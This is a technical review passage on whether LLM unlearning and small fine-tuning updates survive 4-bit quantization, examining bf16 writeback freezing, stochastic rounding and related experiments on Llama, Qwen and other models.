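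*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) includes a short proof that a value lying r above an allowed value rounds up with probability r/Δ if an offset drawn uniformly from a range one step wide is added before rounding. The rounded value is correct on average, and its variance is r(Δ − r), the same formula as for an update of size r. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) restates the stronger classical result that, if the decoder knows the offset and subtracts it after rounding, the remaining error is uniformly distributed over one step and independent of the signal.

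Round-to-nearest quantization of a language model adds no random offset, but the weights' own scatter within their cells has the same effect, which Yuan and Yuan call self-dither. This assumes that weights are spread evenly within their cells and that a weight's position in its cell is independent of its update. Yuan and Yuan call this a "heuristic modeling assumption" and don't claim that it follows from having a large model.

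The first assumption is usually a good approximation. Trained weights follow a bell curve, but if the curve covers several cells, the differences in its height between boundaries average out. For evenly spaced values and a bell curve centred on zero, the projection ratio equals the step Δ times the sum of the curve's heights at all the rounding boundaries. The ratio is still 0.986 when Δ is twice the weights' standard deviation, but drops to 0.43 when Δ is four times the standard deviation.

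A 4-bit step is an eighth of the largest weight in the group. The step would reach twice the weights' standard deviation only if the largest weight were sixteen standard deviations from zero, which is very unlikely in a group of 64 or 128 weights. A step that large is much more likely with a quantizer as coarse as the one in *QUAIL*, whose step was more than ten times the typical size of a Llama-2-7B weight.

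The calculation also assumes a fixed step and an unbounded grid. Real quantizers can change a group's step when fine-tuning changes its largest weight, and they clip weights beyond the end of the grid to the last allowed value. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* notes that the average is no longer exact with this clipping. Since quantizers normally fit the grid to the largest weight, clipping should affect few weights.

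The second assumption fails more easily. Yuan and Yuan measured the projection ratio for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after unlearning with NPO on TOFU. In runs that changed both small and large weights, the ratio was between 0.987 and 1.002 for NF4 and for INT4 at four group sizes. In runs where nearly all the changed weights were near zero, it fell to between 0.08 and 0.66. Those weights were in the middle of a wide cell, and the update was too small to move them out of it.

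In one of the successful runs, which used INT4 with groups of 64, 52 percent of the groups came out exactly the same as before unlearning, but the projection ratio was still 0.993. The running example would give a similar result, because there is a 45 percent chance that none of the 64 weights in a group crosses a boundary. Counting unchanged weights or groups is therefore a poor way to tell whether an update has survived, since the few that did change may contain the whole update.

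### Updates hundreds of times smaller than the step

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, apply the threshold argument to measured updates. They used several existing methods to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unlearn the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Gradient ascent on the whole model changed the weights by 0.0000012 (root mean square). Restricting it to the feed-forward matrices of three layers, which hold 6.6 percent of the weights, raised the change to 0.000021. They put the smallest gap between NF4 values at 0.00084 and concluded that NF4 would round the updates to zero because they were 47 to 828 times too small.

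These published ratios are only approximate. They correspond to a gap of about 0.001, but dividing a gap of 0.00084 by the measured updates gives 40 and 694. The 0.00084 figure is the product of a typical scale of 0.015, the smallest NF4 spacing of 0.0796, and a margin of 0.704 that belongs to the paper's unlearning method. Without the margin, the gap is 0.0012 and the ratios are 56 and 987.

The scale is doubtful too. Sadhu and colleagues report that the average absolute weight is 0.60 times the scale and that about 65 percent of the weights lie within 0.08 times the scale of zero. These figures can't both be true, because even if all the other weights were at the maximum, the average would be only 0.40 times the scale. A larger scale would put the updates even farther below the step, so the threshold argument still applies to them after any of these corrections.

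These updates are unusually small. The whole-model figure is about the size of one AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.000001, the rate Sadhu and colleagues list for their own method. The updates Yuan and Yuan measured on Llama-2-7B were about a hundred times larger.

#### The retain-loss bound

Sadhu and colleagues argue that no method that spreads its updates over the whole model can make them much larger without damaging other knowledge. They approximate the increase in retain loss as

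½ · (F₁δ₁² + F₂δ₂² + …)

Here F is the diagonal Fisher information, the average squared sensitivity of the log-probability of retain-set answers to one weight. If the increase must not exceed ε and all d weights move by the same amount, then

|δ| ≤ √(2ε / (d · F̄))

where F̄ is the average of F over the weights. They use ε = 0.02, d = 8.03 billion and F̄ = 1. The result is √(0.04 / 8,030,000,000), or about 0.0000022, several hundred times below their NF4 gap.

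The arithmetic is correct, but the paper gives F̄ only to an order of magnitude and reports no measurement to support it. If F̄ were 0.0001, the limit would be a hundred times higher, at 0.00022. A value of 1 also seems implausibly large. Summed over 8 billion weights, it implies a gradient length of about 90,000 for a typical retain-set answer. Developers commonly cap the gradient at a length of 1 during training. That cap applies to an average over many examples, which tends to be shorter than the gradient for one example, but averaging is unlikely to explain a factor of 90,000.

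The formula's second weakness is that it adds up the effect of each weight separately, leaving out how changes to different weights can reinforce one another, as gradient ascent is designed to make them do. In the whole-model run, the update was well inside the supposed limit, and the formula predicts a rise in retain loss of about 0.006. But the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 0.603 to 0.235, slightly worse than guessing among four options. An update of a given size can evidently do far more damage than the formula predicts, which makes the limit too loose, while an overestimate of F̄ would make it too strict. The bound is therefore not a reliable guide to how far unlearning can move a weight.

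#### What happened after NF4

If NF4 had rounded the gradient-ascent update to zero, the quantized model would have answered the biology questions about as well as a quantized version of the original. Sadhu and colleagues don't report a 4-bit score for the original, but its full-precision accuracy was 0.763. Gradient ascent cut this to 0.260, and quantizing to NF4 raised it only to 0.310, recovering a tenth of the drop.

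The table shows their accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after NF4 quantization. The last column shows the full-precision MMLU score of the model that had unlearned biology.

| Method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.763 | 0.533 | 0.477 | 0.603 |
| Gradient ascent, whole model | 0.260 → 0.310 | 0.493 → 0.473 | 0.357 → 0.370 | 0.235 |
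| Gradient ascent, three layers | 0.547 → 0.573 | 0.427 → 0.423 | 0.283 → 0.290 | 0.483 |
| NPO | 0.443 → 0.423 | 0.253 → 0.227 | 0.340 → 0.343 | 0.563 |
| SimNPO | 0.250 → 0.250 | 0.233 → 0.233 | 0.270 → 0.277 | 0.295 |
| GU+SimNPO | 0.230 → 0.230 | 0.273 → 0.273 | 0.300 → 0.300 | 0.200 |
| LUNAR | 0.621 → 0.638 | 0.481 → 0.497 | 0.431 → 0.445 | 0.571 |

GU+SimNPO steers SimNPO's updates away from directions that affect the retain set. LUNAR trains one matrix to redirect the model's activations towards those it produces when it can't answer.

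The increase from 0.260 to 0.310 is the largest in the table, and it may be partly chance. Sadhu and colleagues report testing 100 forget-set questions, but a score of 0.763 isn't possible with 100 questions and fits 300. With 300 questions, the increase is 15 more correct answers, and each of the two scores has a standard error of about 0.026.

Gradient ascent had wrecked this model, so what survived NF4 was mostly damage. Its survival still contradicts the claim about rounding, because erasing the update would have repaired the model. NPO is a more useful example because its model still worked. It lowered biology accuracy from 0.763 to 0.443, while MMLU fell only to 0.563, and biology accuracy was slightly lower after NF4. Sadhu and colleagues did not publish measurements of NPO's updates, but they describe the updates as far smaller than the NF4 gap almost everywhere. By their own account,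 updates smaller than that gap survived.

This is consistent with the averaging argument. For gradient ascent on the whole model, the chance that a weight crosses a rounding boundary is at most about 1 in 700, but with 8 billion weights that still allows up to 11.6 million crossings. The signal-to-noise ratio along the update could be as high as 3,400. The true figures are probably lower, because crossings depend on the average change, and a few large changes can raise the root mean square well above it. They would also be lower if the update were concentrated in weights near zero.

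Results for the other main model, Qwen-3-8B, are less consistent. On cybersecurity, NF4 raised SimNPO's accuracy from 0.270 to 0.403 and GU+SimNPO's from 0.333 to 0.443. In both cases, this restored about half of the accuracy that unlearning had removed from the original 0.537. For whole-model gradient ascent on the same questions, the paper reports an increase from 0.360 to 0.377 in the main comparison but from 0.213 to 0.447 in an appendix. Quantization did restore some accuracy, but the paper gives update sizes only for Llama on biology, so it can't show that smaller updates were the cause.

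### A preserved update with an unstable effect

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, measured both the update and the behaviour and found that the two diverged. They studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference from seemingly unrelated training data. They prompted a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the teacher, to love pandas and had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. After discarding anything that wasn't a clean list of numbers, they fine-tuned fresh copies of the model, the students, on 7,500 of the continuations. They trained control models the same way on numbers from a teacher without the panda prompt.

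Each student trained for 342 steps using LoRA adapters, which Masud and Shefa merged into the weights before quantizing. They trained two students and two controls with different random seeds. They then asked each model for its favourite animal in 50 differently worded prompts and recorded the average probability that the answer began with "panda".

For comparison, Masud and Shefa trained two more students on ordinary replies in which the panda-loving teacher openly mentioned pandas. These students learned much faster and reached a panda probability of 98 percent within 20 steps. The researchers used the version saved after nine steps, when the preference was about as strong as in the students trained on numbers.

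They then applied two 4-bit quantizers, NF4 and HQQ (half-quadratic quantization). HQQ adjusts the allowed values in each group to reduce rounding error and, like NF4, needs no sample text. Both used groups of 64 and left the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into token probabilities, in 16 bits. The total rounding errors differed in size by only about 4 percent. The panda probabilities below are in percent, with the two seeds shown separately for the students.

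| Model | 16-bit | HQQ, 4-bit | NF4, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls (average) | 17.3 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| Trained on numbers | 53.1 / 55.8 | 60.9 / 66.9 | 27.9 / 29.5 |
| Trained on panda text | 50.8 / 51.2 | 50.0 / 51.6 | 53.0 / 51.3 |

Masud and Shefa define the strength of the preference as the gap between a student and the controls. In the students trained on numbers, HQQ raised this strength to 1.23 and 1.30 times its 16-bit value, while NF4 cut it to 0.27 and 0.30 times. In the students trained on panda text, the strength stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times its 16-bit value. At 8 bits, HQQ had little effect on either kind of student.

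One quantizer strengthened the behaviour and the other removed most of it, but this difference was not visible in the projection ratios of the weight updates. For the students trained on numbers, the ratio was 0.998 with HQQ and 0.994 with NF4. Their updates had a total length of about 5.7, or a root mean square of roughly 0.00007 over 6.5 billion weights, which is close to the running example. As the averaging argument predicts, 4-bit rounding preserved nearly all of a very small update along its original direction.

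#### The arrangement of the errors

The projection ratio leaves out two kinds of error. One is the noise that quantization adds to the update. The other is the rounding error that a student shares with its base model, which cancels when we subtract one quantized model from the other but still affects how each behaves. Masud and Shefa found that the rounding errors of students and base had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with NF4 and 0.88 with HQQ, so most of the error was shared.

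The mismatch also gives a rough estimate of how many weights changed cells. If the allowed values are evenly spaced, Δ apart, the rounding error has a variance of Δ²/12, and the chance that a weight changed cells is about (1 − cosine)/6. For NF4, that is one weight in 150. For HQQ it would be one in 50, but part of the mismatch may arise because HQQ fits its allowed values to each model separately.

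Masud and Shefa added errors directly to the 16-bit weights to test whether the size of the error or its arrangement mattered. They first added random noise the same size as HQQ's error in each layer. Three draws of this noise lowered the panda probability by 1 to 2, 6 to 9, and 20 to 22 points. HQQ's error, this time including the error in the output layer, raised it by 12 and 16 points.

They then rearranged HQQ's error within each group of 64 weights, either by reversing all the signs or by shuffling the errors among the weights. Neither changes the size of the error in any group. The numbers are the strength of the preference relative to 16 bits, for the two seeds:

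| Error added | Trained on numbers | Trained on panda text |
|---|---|---|
| HQQ error, unchanged | 1.33 / 1.40 | 1.16 / 1.19 |
| Signs reversed | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.93 / 1.11 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.80 / 0.64 |
| Shuffle 3 | 1.52 / 1.58 | 1.02 / 0.92 |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.52 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.82 |

Shuffle 2 suppressed the preference learned from numbers as strongly as NF4 did, and shuffle 3 strengthened it more than HQQ did. The controls changed by less than two points under either shuffle, so these errors weren't simply raising or lowering every model's preference for pandas. HQQ and NF4 probably have no consistent tendency to strengthen or weaken preferences. Each produced one arrangement of errors, and their effects might have been reversed with another model or preference.

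The preference also looked stable inside the model. Masud and Shefa took the average difference between the students' layer 14 activations and the base model's as the direction that fine-tuning had added. Under both 4-bit HQQ and random noise of the same size, this direction had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9 with the 16-bit version and kept more than 93 percent of its strength. However, HQQ raised the panda probability, while the noise lowered it.

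How later layers use that signal must be part of the explanation. Fine-tuning did not change the output layer, but rounding only that layer to 3 bits lowered the panda probability of the students trained on numbers from about 54 percent to 42 percent. The base model stayed at about 17 percent. Rounding can therefore weaken an update's effect by changing other weights that the effect depends on, even when the update itself survives.

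#### Why the openly trained preference held steady

The students trained on panda text were more stable, but Masud and Shefa can't tell whether the training data was the reason, because these students also took nine steps instead of 342. Their weights had moved less, so they should have been more fragile if larger updates always survived rounding better.

This may be because their short training aimed directly at the word "panda", so more of the update lay in the direction that controls the answer. The update from the number sequences was larger, but perhaps only a small part of it affected the answer, and noise could overwhelm that part more easily. Masud and Shefa did not measure this. A better test would compare the two kinds of training at equal update size as well as equal preference strength.

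The study covers one model, one harmless preference and two training seeds, so we can't take the factors of 1.3 and 0.3 as typical. But one case is enough to show that whether an update survives in the weights and whether it survives in behaviour are separate questions. A projection ratio near 1 rules out that rounding erased the update as a whole, but we can't use it to predict how the quantized model will behave. That requires testing the model in the same 4-bit form that people will use.

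## Why do some small updates vanish when others survive?

Small updates usually survive 4-bit rounding on average, but not if the weights that moved all lie in the middle of a wide rounding cell, too far from its edges to cross them. In their preprint of 1 December 2026, Yuan and Yuan trace the problem to common unlearning code that stores the weights in bf16 after every step, which freezes all but the smallest ones. Those are so close to zero that many 4-bit quantizers store them as zero both before and after unlearning.

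### How bf16 freezes the larger weights

A bf16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The fraction bits divide the range between consecutive powers of two into 128 equal parts, so the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. An optimizer calculates a new weight at higher precision than bf16 and then rounds it for storage, which is called writeback rounding. With round-to-nearest, an update smaller than half the local gap leaves the stored weight unchanged.

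| Size of the weight | Gap between bf16 values | Step needed to move the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00195 to 0.0039 | 0.000015 | 0.0000076 |
| 0.0039 to 0.0078 | 0.000031 | 0.0000153 |
| 0.0078 to 0.0156 | 0.000061 | 0.0000305 |
| 0.0156 to 0.0312 | 0.000122 | 0.0000610 |

At a learning rate of 0.00001, one AdamW step moves a weight by at most about 0.00001. That is enough to change a weight of 0.002, but changing a weight of 0.02 takes a step six times larger. With a smaller step, the weight rounds back to its old value, and the next step starts from there. Steps that are too small therefore never add up, even if thousands of them point the same way. The three weights in the running example, which lie between 0.010 and 0.012, could not have received their updates of 0.0001 from this software.

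The table also gives the cutoff between weights that can move and weights that can't. The largest step that Yuan and Yuan recorded was 1.29 times the learning rate, or 0.0000129. This is enough to move a weight just below 0.0039 but not one above it. In general, if no step exceeds B, the cutoff is the smallest power of two, τ, for which

τ / 256 > B

For B = 0.0000129, 256B is 0.0033 and the cutoff τ is 2⁻⁸, or 0.0039. A weight whose magnitude starts below the cutoff can't grow past it, because moving from 0.0039 away from zero would take a step of 0.0000153, which is larger than B.

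Since the cutoff is a power of two, it should stay the same over a range of learning rates and then suddenly double. Yuan and Yuan saw this in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Among weights between 0.0039 and 0.0078, 0.75 percent changed at a constant learning rate of 0.000014, and 98 percent changed at 0.0000165. Most of those changes come from AdamW's first step, which moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate. Typical later steps are less than half as large. When the learning rate rose gradually from near zero, about 99 percent of these weights stayed unchanged even at a peak of 0.0000165.

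### How 4-bit rounding erases what moved

In the running example, the 4-bit step is 0.008, so the zero cell extends from −0.004 to 0.004. Every weight that moved was below 0.0039 both before and after training, so it rounds to zero both times. The larger weights did not move, including the largest, 0.064, so the step is also unchanged. After quantization, the unlearned group is identical to the original.

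The averaging argument fails here because a weight's update depends on its position in its cell. With bf16 storage, only weights in the zero cell move, and none of them can reach that cell's edge.

Yuan and Yuan prove that this erasure must occur in any group whose zero cell extends past the cutoff, if the quantizer rounds each weight separately. The example barely qualifies, because if its largest weight were 0.060, the zero cell would end at 0.00375, and a weight slightly above or below that point could cross. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the proof covered only 18 to 25 percent of INT4 groups of 64 or 128 weights. Even so, more than 95 percent of the groups were unchanged after quantization, because most of the weights that moved happened not to cross a boundary.

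With 8 bits, the zero cell in the example ends at 0.00025. Weights up to 0.0039 span about sixteen cells, so many of them cross boundaries and the averaging argument applies again. This explains how unlearning can survive 8-bit rounding even when most weights are frozen.

Other 4-bit formats behave differently near zero. In the example, NF4 rounds weights between about −0.0029 and 0.0025 to zero, and some of the moving weights fall outside that range. In the bitsandbytes version of FP4, the moving weights can switch only among the three central values, zero and ±0.00033. If they are spread evenly up to the cutoff, an update of 0.0001 makes about 1 in 39 of them switch, by 0.00033 each, so on average only 9 percent of the update remains.

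### Which unlearning code freezes weights

Yuan and Yuan examined seven public unlearning repositories, which contain five distinct training programs. Five of the repositories store only bf16 weights by default when they run on one GPU. They include the code that Zhang and colleagues released with their 2024 paper.

The two most widely used trainers leave most of the model's weights unchanged. The MUSE trainer left 83 percent of Llama-2-7B's weights unchanged, the same share that *QUAIL* found after a different unlearning method. OpenUnlearning, a newer toolkit, left 88 to 95 percent unchanged on one GPU. Its standard setup for several GPUs avoids this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights. Two researchers could therefore run the same method with the same settings, one on a single GPU and the other on several, and get models that respond differently to quantization.

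Freezing also depends on the model and the learning rate. A WMDP trainer that also uses only bf16 changed all but 22 percent of the weights it trained, at a learning rate of 0.00001. It trains three layers of Zephyr-7B, where 80 percent of the weights are already below the cutoff. The default RMU code uses a learning rate five times higher and left only 1.3 percent unchanged. Yuan and Yuan ran or reproduced these four cases but judged some of the other repositories from their source code alone.

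### Changing only the writeback rounding

There are two main ways to stop the freezing. The usual one is to keep a second copy of the weights, called master weights, in fp32, a 32-bit format whose values are spaced 65,536 times more finely than bf16's. The optimizer adds each step to this copy, where small steps can accumulate, and the software rounds the copy to bf16 for the calculations.

Stochastic rounding avoids the extra copy. It rounds each new weight up or down at random, with a proportionally higher chance of choosing the closer value. If a weight near 0.02 should rise by 0.00001, and the gap between representable values is 0.000122, the weight has an 8 percent chance of moving up by the whole gap. A hundred such steps raise it by 0.001 on average, which is the intended total.

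Yuan and Yuan tested whether the writeback rounding causes the recovery by unlearning the MUSE news articles from Llama-2-7B with NPO+GDR. They used the released code, a learning rate of 0.00001, ten passes over the data and three random seeds. One comparison changed only the rounding rule. The table shows the average verbatim recall. The GPTQ column uses one scale per weight-matrix row.

| Model | Weights changed | Full | FP4 | GPTQ | NF4 |
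|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 57.0 | 46.8 | 43.1 | 50.3 |
| Retrained | – | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 20.8 |
| Unlearned, nearest rounding | 17% | 0.0 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 1.4 |
| Same, more precise optimizer state | 17% | 0.0 | 28.9 | 21.9 | 1.6 |
| Unlearned, stochastic rounding | 92% | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.0 |
| Unlearned, fp32 master weights | 100% | 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.1 |

Stochastic rounding cut verbatim recall after FP4 quantization from 30.2 to 0.09. Storing the optimizer's running averages of past gradients in 32 bits made little difference because the new weights still had to be rounded to bf16. With nearest rounding, about 99 percent of the weights that changed were below 0.0039. Only 17.5 percent of Llama-2-7B's weights are that small, so nearly all the weights that could change did.

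Even with nearest rounding, NF4 quantization brought back very little text. Quantization did not restore answers to questions about the articles either, because unlearning had hardly removed them. The model scored 49.4 on those questions before FP4 quantization and 48.4 after it.

### Was the model simply over-trained?

The model trained with stochastic rounding might have resisted quantization merely because training had moved it far past the point of forgetting. Such a model could tolerate a lot of rounding error before any forgotten text returned. After ten passes, its privacy leakage was +109.6, almost as far from the ideal value of zero as the measure allows, and its update was about 2.5 times as large as the one from nearest rounding.

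Yuan and Yuan therefore stopped each run when its privacy leakage was closest to zero, without looking at any quantized results. The run with nearest rounding needed about 2.4 passes to reach that point, and the other two needed 1.1. The verbatim recall scores are again averages over three seeds.

| Writeback | Full | FP4 | GPTQ | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest rounding | 9.1 | 34.0 | 20.2 | 14.4 |
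| Stochastic rounding | 10.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| fp32 master weights | 12.7 | 14.8 | 12.6 | 15.5 |

FP4 raised recall by 24.9 points with nearest rounding and by about 2 points in each of the other runs. The fp32 run's update was now only 25 percent larger than the nearest-rounding run's, so a difference in size is a less likely explanation, though still possible.

The researchers then trained everything again and tested five neighbouring checkpoints around each stopping point. FP4 raised recall by 20 to 27 points in all 15 checkpoints with nearest rounding, and by 0.4 to 4.2 points in the 15 with stochastic rounding. The repeat was useful because the runs weren't exactly reproducible. At the same training step and seed, one model's privacy leakage was +7 in the first set of runs and −32 in the second.

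A comparison between two equally over-trained models also counts against the objection. In a single-seed run, one model was trained for six passes with nearest rounding and the other for four with stochastic rounding. They had the same extreme privacy leakage and almost the same average loss on the forget set, 37.9 and 37.7, where a higher loss means that the model assigns the text a lower probability. After quantization to FP4, the loss fell to 0.5 for the model trained with nearest rounding but was still 37.6 for the one trained with stochastic rounding.

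### Testing the width of the zero cell

If the explanation is right, recovery should depend on whether the zero cell extends past the cutoff. Yuan and Yuan tested this by quantizing one early-stopped checkpoint with GPTQ at four group sizes. A larger group is likely to contain a larger maximum, which widens the zero cell. The table gives the median edge of the zero cell and verbatim recall. Before quantization, recall was 9.1 with nearest rounding and 9.6 with stochastic rounding.

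| Weights per scale | Edge of zero cell | Nearest rounding | Stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0032 | 7.8 | – |
| 128 | 0.0035 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| 256 | 0.0038 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Whole row | 0.0049 | 19.2 | 12.1 |

Recall jumped only when the median edge passed 0.0039. Privacy leakage changed more gradually, from +27 before quantization to −3 with groups of 128, −51 with groups of 256 and −99 with whole rows. The edges are medians, so at 0.0038 many groups already have a zero cell that extends past the cutoff, which may explain the more gradual change.

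The sweep alone is weak evidence, since it used one seed and four settings, and larger groups also cause more rounding error in general. The proof also doesn't cover GPTQ, because GPTQ adjusts weights before rounding them. A different test kept the group size at 128 and widened the INT4 step directly. When the edge of the zero cell moved from 0.0036 to 0.0041, recall rose from 5.7 to 30.8. The score on retained knowledge also rose slightly, from 40.9 to 43.6, so the change was not just general damage. Widening the step further produced no consistent additional increase.

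### Training only the smallest weights

Stochastic rounding changes both where the updates fall and how large they are. To separate the two, Yuan and Yuan trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model entirely in fp32, without bf16 rounding. They used NPO to make it forget some of TOFU's invented authors, but allowed only 9.3 percent of the weights to change. In one set of runs these were weights no larger than 0.00195, in another large weights, and in a third a random selection. The number of trainable weights in each layer was the same across all three sets, and the typical update was between 0.000081 and 0.000086.

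The scores are the probability, in percent, that the model gave to the true answers it was meant to forget, averaged over the answers and three seeds.

| Weights trained | Full | FP4 | NF4 | Projection ratio, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 13.8 | 40.0 | 15.4 | 0.18 |
| Random | 15.5 | 14.6 | 15.7 | 1.00 |
| Large | 16.7 | 15.2 | 16.6 | 1.02 |

In this experiment, updates of nearly the same size vanished when they were near zero and survived elsewhere. Yuan and Yuan acknowledge that the design made erasure near zero almost certain, so the result shows that location can be enough to cause recovery but doesn't rule out other causes.

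Size mattered more in Llama-2-7B. When only the weights up to 0.0039 were trained in fp32, for ten passes and with one seed, GPTQ with one scale per row brought verbatim recall back to 18.9, almost the same as with ordinary bf16 storage. FP4 brought it back to only 8.0, compared with about 30. In another test, a whole-model update was shrunk to three quarters of its size without changing which weights it affected. FP4 then raised recall from 4.7 to 17.6.

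A learning-rate test on the 1-billion-weight model also suggests that updates to near-zero weights can become large enough to withstand much of the loss from quantization. Raising the rate from 0.00001 to 0.000014 did not change the cutoff, and over 99 percent of the changed weights were still near zero. But at the higher rate, quantizing to FP4 raised the probability of the forgotten answers by 7 points instead of 26.

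### Other models

Yuan and Yuan repeated the comparison on TOFU with other model families. Each pair below gives the probability of the forgotten answers with nearest rounding, then with stochastic rounding.

| Model and method | Weights changed | Full | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 11% / 79% | 14.1 / 2.9 | 35.8 / 3.6 | 19.2 / 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GA+GDR | 11% / 74% | 2.2 / 0.0 | 62.7 / 0.0 | 7.2 / 0.0 |
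| Qwen2.5-1.5B, NPO | 5% / 67% | 49.7 / 5.7 | 72.5 / 7.9 | 70.6 / 7.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, NPO | 6% / 59% | 47.5 / 6.2 | 54.9 / 5.3 | 52.5 / 6.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, GA+GDR | 10% / 72% | 58.4 / 8.4 | 58.5 / 9.0 | 57.3 / 9.0 |

Freezing occurred in every model, but it did not always lead to recovery. In Qwen3.8-27B, where the researchers trained only four of the 64 layers, nearest rounding lowered the probability by just three points from the original 61.3, which left almost nothing to recover. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma, unlearning stalled halfway, and 4-bit rounding then undid part of what it had achieved. The clearest recoveries are in Llama-3.1-8B, though the zeros for GA+GDR with stochastic rounding are weak evidence of resistance, because unlearning may again have gone too far in that model.

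In one case, freezing did no visible harm after quantization. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, Zephyr-7B, unlearned with nearest rounding, scored 34.0 percent in full precision and 33.4 percent after FP4 quantization. Its weights are so small that the 4-bit steps are small too, and most of the updates fell outside the region that FP4 flattens.

### What the fixes cost

Keeping an fp32 master copy of the weights takes more memory than stochastic rounding. Training Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 74.6 GiB with the copy and 48.1 GiB with stochastic rounding. On the 1-billion-weight model, stochastic rounding took 422 milliseconds per training step, compared with 419 for nearest rounding.

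Stochastic rounding adds noise. In one comparison, its total update was 1.7 times as long as the one from fp32 master weights, and two runs that differed only in their random rounding had updates with a cosine similarity of 0.29. Another remedy, Kahan summation, stores each weight's rounding error in a second bf16 number and adds it back later. It used no randomness, and its update had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the fp32 one.

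Any of these fixes makes unlearning stronger at the same learning rate, which can damage knowledge that the model should keep. With GA+GDR on Qwen2.5-1.5B, stochastic rounding reduced the probability of retained answers from 90.7 percent to 26.1 percent. Cutting the learning rate to 0.000002 and stopping after five passes kept that probability at 59 percent, but the probability of the forgotten answers was then 16.5 percent. On MUSE Books, stochastic rounding eliminated the recovery after FP4 quantization, but the full-precision retain-set score varied widely between seeds and averaged 32.2, compared with 56.2 for nearest rounding. Yuan and Yuan recommend checking what share of the trained weights has moved and, if it is low, changing the writeback and the learning rate together.

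Stochastic rounding didn't protect against every quantizer. With it, quantizing the ten-pass news model to INT4 raised recall from zero to 15.1 with one scale for every 512 weights, and to 17.4 with one scale per row. With nearest rounding, recall was 30.3 and 24.6, so the advantage of stochastic rounding shrank as quantization became coarser.

Most results come from three seeds, and those for Llama-3.1-8B come from two. With three seeds, the exact paired test that Yuan and Yuan report can't give a p-value below 0.25, no matter how large the difference is. The main effect was large and appeared with every seed, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the precise thresholds are less certain.

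### What remains of the 2024 explanation

The new experiments only partly support the 2024 explanation that the updates were too small to survive quantization. With fp32 master weights or stochastic rounding, unlearning usually survived even though the updates were still far smaller than the 4-bit step.

A low learning rate is still a cause because it makes the updates smaller. It also lowers the cutoff, so fewer weights can move, and those that do are closer to zero. On MUSE News with nearest rounding, doubling the rate to 0.00002 reduced recall after FP4 from about 30 to 0.9. Halving the original rate raised it to 44.6, and NF4 also failed, with recall of 38.4. In the running example, halving the rate lowers the cutoff to 0.00195, which is inside NF4's zero cell. These results fit the 2024 finding that a higher learning rate largely prevented recovery.

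Freezing might also explain why Llama's earlier fine-tuning on the news articles survived rounding better than unlearning did. If MUSE's developers kept an fp32 copy of the weights when they trained the original models, those updates would have spread across all the weights. This is a guess, because Yuan and Yuan audited only unlearning code.

The 2024 results don't all fit, however. Zhang and colleagues saw recall return to about 30 with both GPTQ and AWQ. Yuan and Yuan, using groups of 128, found recall of no more than 0.2 with either method in the ten-pass models. Zhang and colleagues don't give their group sizes, and larger groups could account for the difference. On Books, FP4 brought recall back to 28, less than half of the 66 that Zhang and colleagues measured after 4-bit rounding. Freezing is a well-supported cause of recovery in this software, but it may not account for all of the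 original effect.

### Frozen weights in other kinds of training

Reinforcement learning, like unlearning, can leave most bf16 weights unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared released models with the models they were trained from. In twelve models trained with reinforcement learning, 36 to 92 percent of the weights were unchanged. These models had attempted tasks such as maths problems and been rewarded for answers that a program can verify. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left 0.6 to 18.8 percent of the weights unchanged in three models.

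Zhu and colleagues argue that bf16 alone can't explain the difference, because a common reinforcement-learning framework keeps its optimizer state in 32 bits. They found that training a given model repeatedly favours the same regions of its weight matrices. They say bf16 hides the smaller changes elsewhere, and most of the weights that had seemed frozen changed when they raised the learning rate.

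In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 percent of bf16 weights stayed the same from one training step to the next, although almost all of them received a nonzero gradient. They trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.000003. But their trainer kept fp32 master weights, so small changes could accumulate until they were large enough to alter the bf16 value. Software that stores only bf16 weights discards those changes at every step.

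Even temporary freezing can slow training. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with fp32 master weights and a learning rate of 0.000001. After four steps, 98.8 percent of its bf16 weights still had their initial values, compared with 90.8 percent in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more fraction bits. The model also learned in fewer rounds with FP16. Stochastic rounding closed this speed gap. Doubling the learning rate did too, but at high rewards the model's outputs drifted about 1.5 times as far from the starting model's as they did with FP16. Yuan and Yuan also cite a preprint by Gao and Gao (2026), who write in its title that bf16 rounding "silently discards most RL policy updates".

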